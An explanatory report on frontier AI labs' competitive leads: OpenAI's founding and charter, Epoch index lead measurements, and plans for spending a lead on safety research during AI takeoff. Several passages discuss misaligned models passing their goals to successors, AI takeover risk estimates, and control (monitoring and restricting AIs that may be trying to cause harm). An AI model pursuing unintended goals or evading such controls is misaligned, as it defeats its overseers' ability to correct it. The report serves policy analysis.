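# Can the Most Capable AI Lab Lead on Safety? Leads, Consolidation and Open Releases

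## What does it mean for the leading AI lab to lead on safety?

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division. Usually one company is somewhat ahead of the rest, and people who study the risks of AI disagree about whether that is good. Some hope that a company with a comfortable lead could slow down, test its systems properly and solve safety problems before anyone overtakes it. Others expect such a company to keep going at the same pace, or fear what it could do with the power that a lead brings. OpenAI's founders were already arguing about this in 2015.

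### The basic terms

A *frontier lab* is a company or project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Most businesses that sell AI products rent a model from a frontier lab, much as hundreds of airlines fly large jets built by only a few manufacturers.

A lab's *lead* is the time, in months, that the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. A lab with a six-month lead, for example, could pause for four months and still be ahead. A lab can also have a *lead in resources*, meaning more chips, money, data or staff than its rivals. Those resources may give it a lead in time, but only once it has used them.

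Capability research makes models able to do more, and safety research makes them less likely to cause serious harm. The *safety tax* is the extra time or computing power a developer spends, or the performance it gives up, to make a system safer. A restaurant that throws out yesterday's fish has a similar burden, since its customers may not taste the difference and can eat for less next door. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, a policy statement from late 2026, that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure for that cost.

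*Race dynamics* are the pressure on each developer to move faster or take more risk because rivals might get ahead. Editors at two newspapers chasing the same scandal face similar pressure. Each would like to check one more source but worries that the other paper will print tonight. This pressure can arise even if neither editor is reckless, and even if the other paper doesn't have the story.

### What a safety leader might do

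"Leading on safety" can mean several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A lab might *spend its lead* by holding back its next, more capable model and putting people and chips into safety research while its rivals close part of the gap. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and takes on four months of extra safety work. It ends up two months ahead, provided that its rivals do not speed up. But the model after that may also need four months of extra work, which would leave the lab two months behind unless its rivals had accepted a similar delay or it had found a way to rebuild its lead.

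A lab might instead *set standards that rivals follow*. It publishes its tests, or announces conditions under which it will not proceed, and counts on customers, employees or governments to expect the same of other labs. The lab does not need a long lead for this, but it does need rivals, or somebody with power over them, to find the standard worth adopting.

Or a lab might try to *keep less careful developers from being the first* to reach whatever level of AI one thinks is decisive. On this view, the lab does good by taking the position a worse developer would otherwise hold, even if it never slows down.

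These aims can require opposite behaviour. A lab that uses up its lead chooses to go more slowly than it could, while a lab determined to arrive first has a reason to hurry. Both can sincerely claim to be leading on safety. An outsider who sees only that a company is moving fast has little evidence of whether it is worried about careless rivals or just ambitious.

### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set out wanting to be the first to build general AI. Much of the evidence comes from private messages that became public through a lawsuit and are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen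 anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement".

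The reasoning is that nobody can stop AI, so somebody will be first, and it had better be somebody other than the present front-runner. This leaves out how the new entrant affects the race. Competition for staff, at least, was fierce from the start. On the day of OpenAI's launch, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at the new lab "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised the salaries of its founding team by $100,000 each. By February Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress", and that in his experience it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. These events don't show that either lab cut corners on safety, but they do show how quickly the founders of a lab meant as a safeguard came to think like competitors.

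In public, OpenAI emphasized sharing. OpenAI (2015) announced a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges and argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a "leading research institution" able to put a good outcome for all above its own self-interest. OpenAI hoped to become that institution. It also wanted AI to be as widely and evenly distributed as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a copy of the announcement posted the same day by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, is slightly more cautious. It has "as is possible safely", whereas the version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". OpenAI's early policy was to publish its research, but within weeks Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as AI drew nearer.

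OpenAI's founders had two ideas of how to make AI safe. One was that nobody should be far ahead. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, wrote in a draft reply to a magazine's fact checker that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. A month later Musk wrote that the power of AI should not lie with any one company or person, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." The other idea was that OpenAI should lead. Altman had proposed to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and in July 2017 Sutskever, another founder, sent Musk and Brockman a list of what "the business of building safe AGI" would take. OpenAI should have the best results each year, go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".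 With enough funding, he wrote, it had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI would be born. His plan called for a large lead in resources, although OpenAI had defined itself against concentrated power.

The founders noticed that the problem applied to themselves. When they negotiated over a for-profit structure in 2017, Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (*OpenAI Email Archives*). They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, and concluded that it would be a bad idea to give Musk the means to do so. They warned him that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). Musk left, and later sued OpenAI and its leaders for betraying the nonprofit vision. In May 2026, a jury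 found that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026). The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI kept to its founding purpose.

### The promise to stop competing

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter, a page of principles for pursuing its mission. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the section on long-term safety, OpenAI warned of a race late in AGI's development that left no time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

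The promise is about what a lab should do when it is behind. If the runner-up drops out and helps the leader, the leader loses its closest rival, and its lead over the remaining labs may grow. The leader would then have more time for safety work. The runner-up's exit would be a voluntary form of *consolidation*, a fall in the number of separate frontier projects.

The two years refer to the expected time until AGI, not the size of the other project's lead. A project one month ahead of OpenAI could meet the condition. OpenAI could meet it at the same time, and the charter has no rule for who should yield in that case. OpenAI also did not say who would estimate the odds or decide whether a rival was value-aligned. The second judgement matters more, because a lab that distrusts its closest rival can keep racing without breaking the promise. Musk, for example, would probably not have called DeepMind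 value-aligned in 2016, when he accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

The same charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over AGI's effect on society. OpenAI therefore promised to stay near the front and, in the right circumstances, to stop competing. The two commitments are compatible in principle but hard to keep, because a lab that has spent years and a great deal of money staying at the front has to recognise when to stop, and its staff and investors have to accept that decision.

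In 2018 OpenAI's proposed remedy for a dangerous race was for one developer to withdraw and help another, but by 2026 it wanted all developers to keep competing under shared rules. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) did not repeat the promise to stop and assist. He wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone", and that he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts on serious safety problems before going further. In its statement of late 2026, OpenAI rejected a race that one company wins outright. It called for common standards that would require any developer to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, so that more careful developers would not fall behind as a result.

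### Anthropic's case for a place at the frontier

Anthropic's founders, who included developers of GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early large language models, had a different reason for wanting a careful lab near the front. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research is an experimental science whose most important experiments need the largest models, partly because some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself or another model to follow written principles, do not work on small models. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to produce convincing evidence of it, which Anthropic expected to be possible only by working with such models.

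Anthropic argued that outside researchers could not do this work with someone else's models, because the ordinary access a paying customer gets is too shallow. It held that researchers have to develop such models themselves to study their internal workings or experiment with their training.

This is an argument for access to frontier models. It does not by itself show that a careful lab should be in first place, since a lab a few months behind the leader could do nearly all the work that Anthropic described. It also does not settle whether the work is worth the acceleration it may cause. Anthropic acknowledged that safety research might hasten the arrival of dangerous systems, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. To limit the first risk, it generally did not publish its capability research. It also trained a first version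 of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research before any public release, and began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. People disagree about whether the argument for being at the frontier has held up as the companies have grown.

Anthropic also wanted to set standards. It planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards, and to letting an independent organisation evaluate them.

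### What the optimistic case assumes

Even if the leading lab is careful, its lead will make AI development safer only if the lead is long enough for useful work, the extra time reduces risk, the lab chooses to use the time that way, and its dominance doesn't create worse dangers than it prevents.

How long a lead the lab needs depends on the safety tax, and nobody knows how large that will be for systems that do not yet exist. The lab also has to know roughly how far ahead it is. A lab that mistakes a ten-month lead for a two-month one will hurry unnecessarily, and one that makes the opposite mistake could lose its lead.

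Whether time helps depends on how hard the safety problem is. In 2023, Anthropic distinguished three possibilities to explain its choice of research, and they apply equally to the value of a lead. If existing methods are already nearly sufficient, catastrophe is unlikely even without a pause, so pausing helps little. If safety is difficult but solvable with a large scientific effort, months of concentrated work could matter a great deal, and the optimistic case for a lead is strongest. If safety is essentially unsolvable, more time for the leader's own engineers will not produce a safe system, and the best use of a lead is to gather evidence of this and persuade the world to stop.

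The leader's willingness is harder to judge from its statements. A promise to be careful, made before there is a valuable product to release, becomes much harder to keep when a finished model could bring in revenue, attract staff and pay for the next round of chips, and when the leader cannot see what its rivals are doing. OpenAI complained in its statement of late 2026 that it was making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

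Dominance by one company is dangerous even if that company is careful about the safety of its models, because it can still hold more power than anyone should. This danger is also a reason to be wary of a long lead. A three-week lead gives a company little power over anyone, but it also allows very little safety research. A two-year lead could allow much more, but it would put one company in the position that OpenAI's founders feared Google, and later Musk, would hold.

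## How far ahead is the leading lab?

Since 2024, the leading AI lab has usually been between a few weeks and about four months ahead of its nearest rival. No lab has a lead of a year or two that outsiders can measure. OpenAI was the last to lead by nearly a year, after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. These figures cover only models that labs have made public, and at least one lab has stronger models in-house.

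### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring a lead requires a common scale, but AI companies do not all report the same tests. Also, once several models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines more than 50 tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch fits a single statistical model to all the results, so it can compare AI models that took different tests. It sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, 150.

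Epoch AI acknowledges that a developer can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, which makes its score overstate its ability. Scores also shift a little whenever new data come in. In Epoch AI's July 2026 figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but in the September figures Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead.

### Time at the top and months of lead

GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

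In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the top spot passed from one company to another nine times over this period. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but that counts changes of model, and OpenAI often replaced its own. OpenAI held the top spot almost continuously from September 2024 to June 2026. Google took it twice, in March and November 2025, and lost it within about three weeks each time.

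So OpenAI was in front for most of 21 months, but it was never 21 months ahead. A cyclist can wear the yellow jersey for two weeks with an advantage of ten seconds. A better measure of a lead is how long a rival took to match each new record. The September data give these waits for five of OpenAI's records:

| OpenAI model | Released | First rival model to match its score | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
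| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 11½ months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | just over 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | just over 3 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1½ months |

Another OpenAI model, o3, seems to have had a longer lead if only an exact match counts, because no rival equalled its score for seven months after its release in April 2025. But Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, came within 0.2 points of it after twelve weeks, a difference far too small for the index to detect.

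The index can also be used to estimate the lead before the rival catches up. Suppose the leader's best model scores 167 and the runner-up's scores 165. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. At that rate, a two-point lead is 2/14 of a year, or 1.7 months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about 15 points a year since April 2024 gives 1.6 months.

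Before April 2024 the pace was about 8 points a year, and the same two-point gap would have been a three-month lead. A fixed difference in ability is a shorter lead in time when all labs are improving faster. The slower pace back then may partly explain why GPT-4 stayed on top for so long.

These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress. The index is precise enough to show that no lab is a year ahead, but not to reliably distinguish a two-month lead from no lead.

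Releases from November 2026 look similar. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. On a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 scores 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September and scores 57, so all three companies passed it within three months.

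Even the ranking of the labs depends on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the company's model 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work.

### How much time does extra computing power buy?

A lab with twice as many chips as its rival is less far ahead than it may sound, because the rival is buying chips too. Suppose that the computing power used to train the best models grows by a factor *g* each year, and that the leader has *R* times as much as the runner-up. The runner-up reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, where *g* to the power *t* equals *R*. So:

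*t* = log *R* / log *g*

Globaia, a website that charts trends in AI, puts the growth in computing power at about fivefold a year. At that rate, twice a rival's computing power gives a lead of about five months. A one-year lead takes five times the rival's computing power, and a two-year lead takes 25 times. The same advantage would last longer if growth across the industry slowed. At threefold a year, twice the computing power would give a lead of between seven and eight months, and nine times would be enough for two years.

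The formula assumes that only computing power matters, which is false. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about seven and a half times as much computing power as GPT-5, although it labels its figures for both models speculative. By the formula, xAI should have been 15 months ahead of OpenAI, but Grok 4 came out only four weeks before GPT-5 and scored three points lower.

The other exception is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It came within a point of GPT-5 in April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5's release, with roughly a seventh of the estimated computing power. The formula alone predicts a wait of 14 months.

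Better training methods account for some of these differences. They can substitute for many chips, and they spread when researchers publish or change employers. Skilled staff matter for the same reason. A lab must also divide its chips between training new models, running experiments and serving customers, so the company with the most chips may not have the most available for its next model. Because the formula omits these factors, it is a poor forecast for any particular lab and is more useful as a check on claims about what a lead in resources could achieve.

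Current market shares give no sign that any company is large enough to obtain 25 times its nearest rival's computing power. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each part of the industry is by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A market with one seller scores 10,000. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150, the same as a market shared equally by about nine companies, and cloud computing scores 1,410. These scores are based on shares of use, which are not the same as shares of training chips.

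Production is more concentrated further up the supply chain. One company does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If a lab gained a 25-fold advantage, it would therefore more likely be because a government or supplier had cut off its rivals than because it had outspent them.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

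Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the time these models take to match the frontier shows how long a new capability stays with a few companies. Epoch AI's scores and release dates allow a rough estimate. DeepSeek-R1 passed OpenAI's o1-mini in January 2025, after about four months. Open-weight models reached GPT-5's score in April 2026, after about eight months. In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed GPT-5.3 Codex, which had set a record five months earlier.

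Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight ones, have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That fits a lag of four to eight months. The true lag may be longer if developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for well-known tests.

A lab's lead over the general public is thus longer than its lead over its nearest competitor, but still well under two years. On this record, a frontier lab that wanted to keep a capability out of circulation until it had found a defence would have about half a year.

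The overall lag is an unreliable guide to the lag in hacking. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without its blocks on risky cybersecurity and biology requests. Mediasat reports that both beat Anthropic's older Opus 5.5 on nearly every test the company ran. Yet Mythos 5.2 found only about 10% more software vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 on one internal test, and was roughly level with it on Anthropic's other evaluations of that skill. A model can be well ahead in general ability without being far ahead in hacking, and the reverse could happen too. Open-weight models might therefore be closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability, or further from it.

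### What the public scores leave out

Public scores cover only the models a lab has released, but its lead depends on what it can do now, and the difference can be large. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and published a report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training one in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three were better than any model the public had seen.

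At 14 points a year, a lab that withholds a model for three months hides 3.5 points of progress, more than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in the September data. If both labs wait equally long, the gap between their released models is still about right. But if the apparent runner-up waits three months longer than the apparent leader, it may be ahead. Neither lab can easily check which is ahead, and this affects how willing a leader is to slow down.

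Nobody has published a comparable outside study of OpenAI or Google. METR's findings show that Anthropic was further along than its products suggested, but not that it was further ahead of its rivals, which may also have had unreleased models.

### Will leads grow once AI does AI research?

Many people who expect a decisive lead think it will come from AI itself rather than from chips or secrecy. A lab with the best AI can use it to write code and run experiments, so its next model arrives sooner and helps even more with the one after that. The first lab to reach this stage might keep increasing its lead over the others.

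METR's report contains some of the best evidence that the first part is happening. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version of the report, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

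Staff using Anthropic's best internal model also estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. Yet the models themselves improved only about twice as fast, probably because people overestimate how much AI helps them and because faster work on some tasks leaves them waiting for others.

The case for a continuing acceleration depends heavily on the unreleased models, because the public frontier gives it less support. Epoch AI finds that a straight line describes the public frontier well from September 2024 to June 2026. By mid-August no public model had set a new record, and the best score was two points below the line. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the acceleration is real and alarming, but accepts that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had not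 changed apart from one jump.

A doubling of speed might also happen once and then stop. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the pace of research. If the next generation takes the same amount of research as the last, it arrives in half the time, and the one after that in a quarter. But if each generation takes twice as much research as the one before, the extra speed only offsets the extra difficulty, and progress continues at a steady rate. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of this question as well, so readers cannot judge how thoroughly METR checked.

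Even if the acceleration continues, a lead measured in months need not grow. If two labs follow exactly the same path two months apart, and AI doubles the leader's speed, the leader pulls away for two months. Then the runner-up reaches the same point, gets the same doubling, and is still two months behind. The gap in ability has grown, because two months now contain twice as much progress, between four and five index points instead of a little over two. This could matter a great deal for the leader's power over others, but it doesn't give the leader any more time to pause and stay in front.

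The lead will grow in months as well only if the leader has something that the runner-up will lack when it reaches the same stage, such as more chips, bought with the income from better products, or a secret method. The lead would shrink if the runner-up could copy the leader's methods or use the leader's models in its own research.

That last possibility depends on what companies sell. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI offers it to ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers. A leader that wanted its advantage in AI research to compound would have a reason to keep such a model to itself, but it would lose the revenue that would have paid for its next chips.

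## What could a lab do with a lead of a year or two?

A lab with a lead of a year or two could slow down and use the time for safety research. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, calls this "burning a lead". He distinguishes it from "dropping out of the race", where a lab slows down even though it will fall behind. A cautious lab can burn its lead without a treaty, a law or its rivals' consent. But it gains only as much time as the length of its lead, and no lab today has a measured lead of a year.

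Several researchers have written plans for a leader anyway. Some assume a month or two, others a decade.

### How time becomes safety

Most of the plans focus on the *takeoff period*, when AI takes over the work of building better AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, says this period starts when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. It ends when AI outperforms the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the project's example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed. Each model would do much of the work of training the next, so a *misaligned* model, one with goals its developers never intended, could pass those goals on before anyone had studied it properly.

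A lab that pauses at this stage keeps its existing models but stops training more capable ones, which frees a great many chips. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a lab's computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. In his standard example, a lab at full speed gives half of it to capability research and 5% to safety. If that lab paused and moved all its capability computing to safety, its safety researchers would have 11 times as much computing power. They would not get 11 times the results, because research also depends on ideas. But some safety work does need a lot of chips, such as running one AI to monitor everything another AI does.

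Safety research is often hard to distinguish from capability research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. It proposes requiring companies to publish what they do with the computing power they set aside for safety, so that competitors also get any capability advance. A lab that pauses voluntarily has the same difficulty without this outside check. Its managers could sincerely believe that they had stopped advancing capabilities while their best engineers, now on the safety team, made the next model better.

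Testing takes time because a lab that finds a problem has to fix it and test again. Anthropic researchers describe a cycle in which the lab audits a model with several methods at once, including examining its internal workings. If the lab finds signs of misalignment, it looks for the cause, rewinds the training to before the problem arose and tries again. It repeats this until the model appears well aligned, or until consistent failure forces the lab to change its plans and explain why. A lab with a rival three weeks behind might get through the cycle only once. It would also be tempted to train away the warning sign without fixing the cause, since that is quicker.

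The lab also has to protect its lead from theft. A model's *weights* are its trained parameters, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that labs may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help, so months of security work by the lab alone may not be enough. Even so, the AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capability research while speeding up security work could leave American companies further ahead at the capability levels that matter, because there would be less to steal in the meantime.

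The leading lab will often be the first to see a new danger, and can show it to people who have the power to slow everyone down. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that governments need to see how frontier capabilities are developing, and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Governments need time for this, so if a lab waits until the last month of its lead to raise the alarm, they probably won't be able to do much.

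### Plans for a month, a year and a decade

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by political will, and so by how much time safety work gets. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. His Plan A needs strong international cooperation and gives safety work ten years. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort on safety.

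The plans in between differ in who is willing to act. In Plan B, a government cares enough to consider sabotaging rival projects. In Plan C, a responsible company leads and will spend its lead on safety, but has less help. In Plan D, the company's leadership keeps training stronger models and its safety staff do what they can. Greenblatt thinks people should work mainly on C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence.

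The ten years account for only part of the 68-point difference between Plans A and E. A world that could agree on Plan A would also have more careful companies, better security and more money for research, and some of those would reduce the risk even on a short schedule.

A lead of a year or two is longer than Plan C assumes. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft research notes on how a company should act under Plan C, assumes a lead of one to 12 months and company leaders who are willing to slow down for several months but are still biased towards going ahead. This is close to the optimistic picture of a safety-minded leader, yet "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". The notes recommend how to make the best of limited time, and they say real companies will probably act much less reasonably.

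Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) sets out a plan for an imaginary developer, Magma, that takes the risks seriously. Magma scales up its models aggressively until they substantially accelerate AI research. Before that point, it spends most of its safety resources on raising awareness of the risks, preparing to have AI do safety research, and building extreme security. Afterwards, it aims for AI that it can trust to replace its human safety researchers, or for a long pause coordinated with others. If neither is possible, it may have to sacrifice its own position. Under this plan, the careful lab races first and slows down later, and an outsider would struggle to tell Magma from an ordinary ambitious company until quite late.

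The AI Futures Project has two plans, and neither relies on a single lab. Its *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a cautious decade spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. No lab could arrange the delay or make other companies this open on its own, however long its lead.

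The project's other plan is for the United States alone. It might begin with a short mandatory pause. The government could then require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another option is to bar companies from using models less than nine months old in AI research. The project's preferred system, which has yet to be built, is a cap on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set the maximum, at roughly 1% a month in the project's example. Companies would then benefit from any measure that lowers their risk, including some that a simple speed limit would not reward, such as withdrawing a misaligned model or using a less efficient design that people can understand.

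Carlsmith supports this kind of collective restraint and is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones. He worries about relying on one lab's lead because every lab may be racing, some of them to gain a lead they can later use for safety, which would leave no lab with much of a lead. He still sees a point in technical work, because if restraint succeeds, someone has to use the extra time. A ban on all AI research would also stop the alignment research it was meant to allow.

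### Should a lab spend its lead early or late?

Most of the plans would save a lead for late in the takeoff period. Today, people do safety research on fairly weak models. Later, AI could do much of the research, and researchers could study systems that resemble the ones they are afraid of. The AI Futures Project also thinks that going too fast is more dangerous at that stage.

In the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the lab pauses by default when its models are capable enough that they could take over AI research and AI safety research from people if they were trustworthy. It then spends most of its lead finding out whether the models are trustworthy and making them so. If it succeeds, it hands the research over to them. It keeps some of the lead in reserve, because the AIs will need time to make their own successors safe and a rival close behind would force them to hurry.

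The lab has to reach that point safely first. Before the handover it would rely on *control*, which means monitoring and restricting AIs so that they can't do serious harm even if they are trying to. If control might fail before then, the lab could pause sooner. But according to the roadmap, a lab with a short lead probably does better to accept some risk of losing control on the way, because that leaves it more time to make the handover safe. Slowing down early makes more sense if the lab's security is so poor that rivals depend on what they steal from it, since the lab then loses little of its lead. A lab with a very large lead can also pause early and still have time for a second pause at the handover. A two-year lead would be large enough for this, so the usual advice to wait until the handover before pausing applies to labs that are only months ahead.

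There are also practical reasons to start slowing down early. A company or government that promises to stop at a certain milestone may change its mind, or may still be arguing over whether AI has reached it when AI passes the next one. The AI Futures Project's staff are confident that aggressive slowing should start around when AI automates coding. They disagree about whether it should start now, but they all want to practise with milder measures.

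### A worked example of a pause

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to quantify a pause. Most of the paper is about competing labs, but its model begins with a single developer going through the takeoff period.

*Computing power* drives research and doubles every six months. *Capability* runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. Research speeds up as capability rises, so the second half of the scale takes only about three of the 18 months. *Safety knowledge* builds up as the lab does safety research. The *hazard* is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A model of a given capability adds to the hazard for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one adds to it because nobody knows what the new model will be like.

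Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. At Gan's standard rate, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been.

Now suppose that the lab pauses for *L* months at the start of the takeoff period and then continues at full speed. Let *f* be the fraction of the later hazard that remains after the extra research:

*f* = *e*^(−0.0861 × *L*)

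The total hazard *H* is then:

*H* = 0.0273 × (1 − *f*) + 1.386 × *f*

The first part is the danger from the lab's existing model during the pause. The second is the danger of the takeoff period, which would total 1.386 without a pause and is reduced by what the lab has learned. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). For a 12-month pause, *f* is 0.356, so *H* is 0.018 + 0.493 = 0.511, and the probability is 40%.

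| Length of pause | Probability of catastrophe | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment, fed into the model |
| 1.6 months | 70% | This report's own arithmetic |
| 6 months | 57% | This report's own arithmetic |
| 12 months | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment, fed into the model |
| 24 months | 18% | This report's own arithmetic |

The 75% and the 40% are judgments that Gan put into the model. The AI Futures Project gave both "for the sake of example", and its 40% was for the cap on risk described above, under which companies would slow down and take other precautions. Gan assigned the 40% to a 12-month pause instead, then set the productivity of safety research to produce it. So the table isn't evidence that a year's pause nearly halves the risk, because he assumed it would.

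If one accepts those two numbers, the equation implies that a lead of 1.6 months, which is about what a two-point advantage on Epoch AI's index corresponds to, lowers the risk by only five percentage points even if the lab uses all of it to pause. Every eight months of pause roughly halves the remaining hazard, so the first year lowers the risk by 35 percentage points and the second by 22. A lower starting risk gives the same pattern on a smaller scale. In Gan's alternative version, the risk at full speed is 25%, and a 12-month pause reduces it to 10%.

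The table also assumes that the lab keeps using 5% of its computing power for safety. Gan's formula gives safety research diminishing returns, but adding all the computing power used for capabilities would still make the lab learn a little over twice as fast. A six-month pause would then bring the risk to about 37%, slightly lower than after a 12-month pause at the usual effort. A lab with a short lead therefore has more to gain from moving its chips to safety research than from a few extra weeks.

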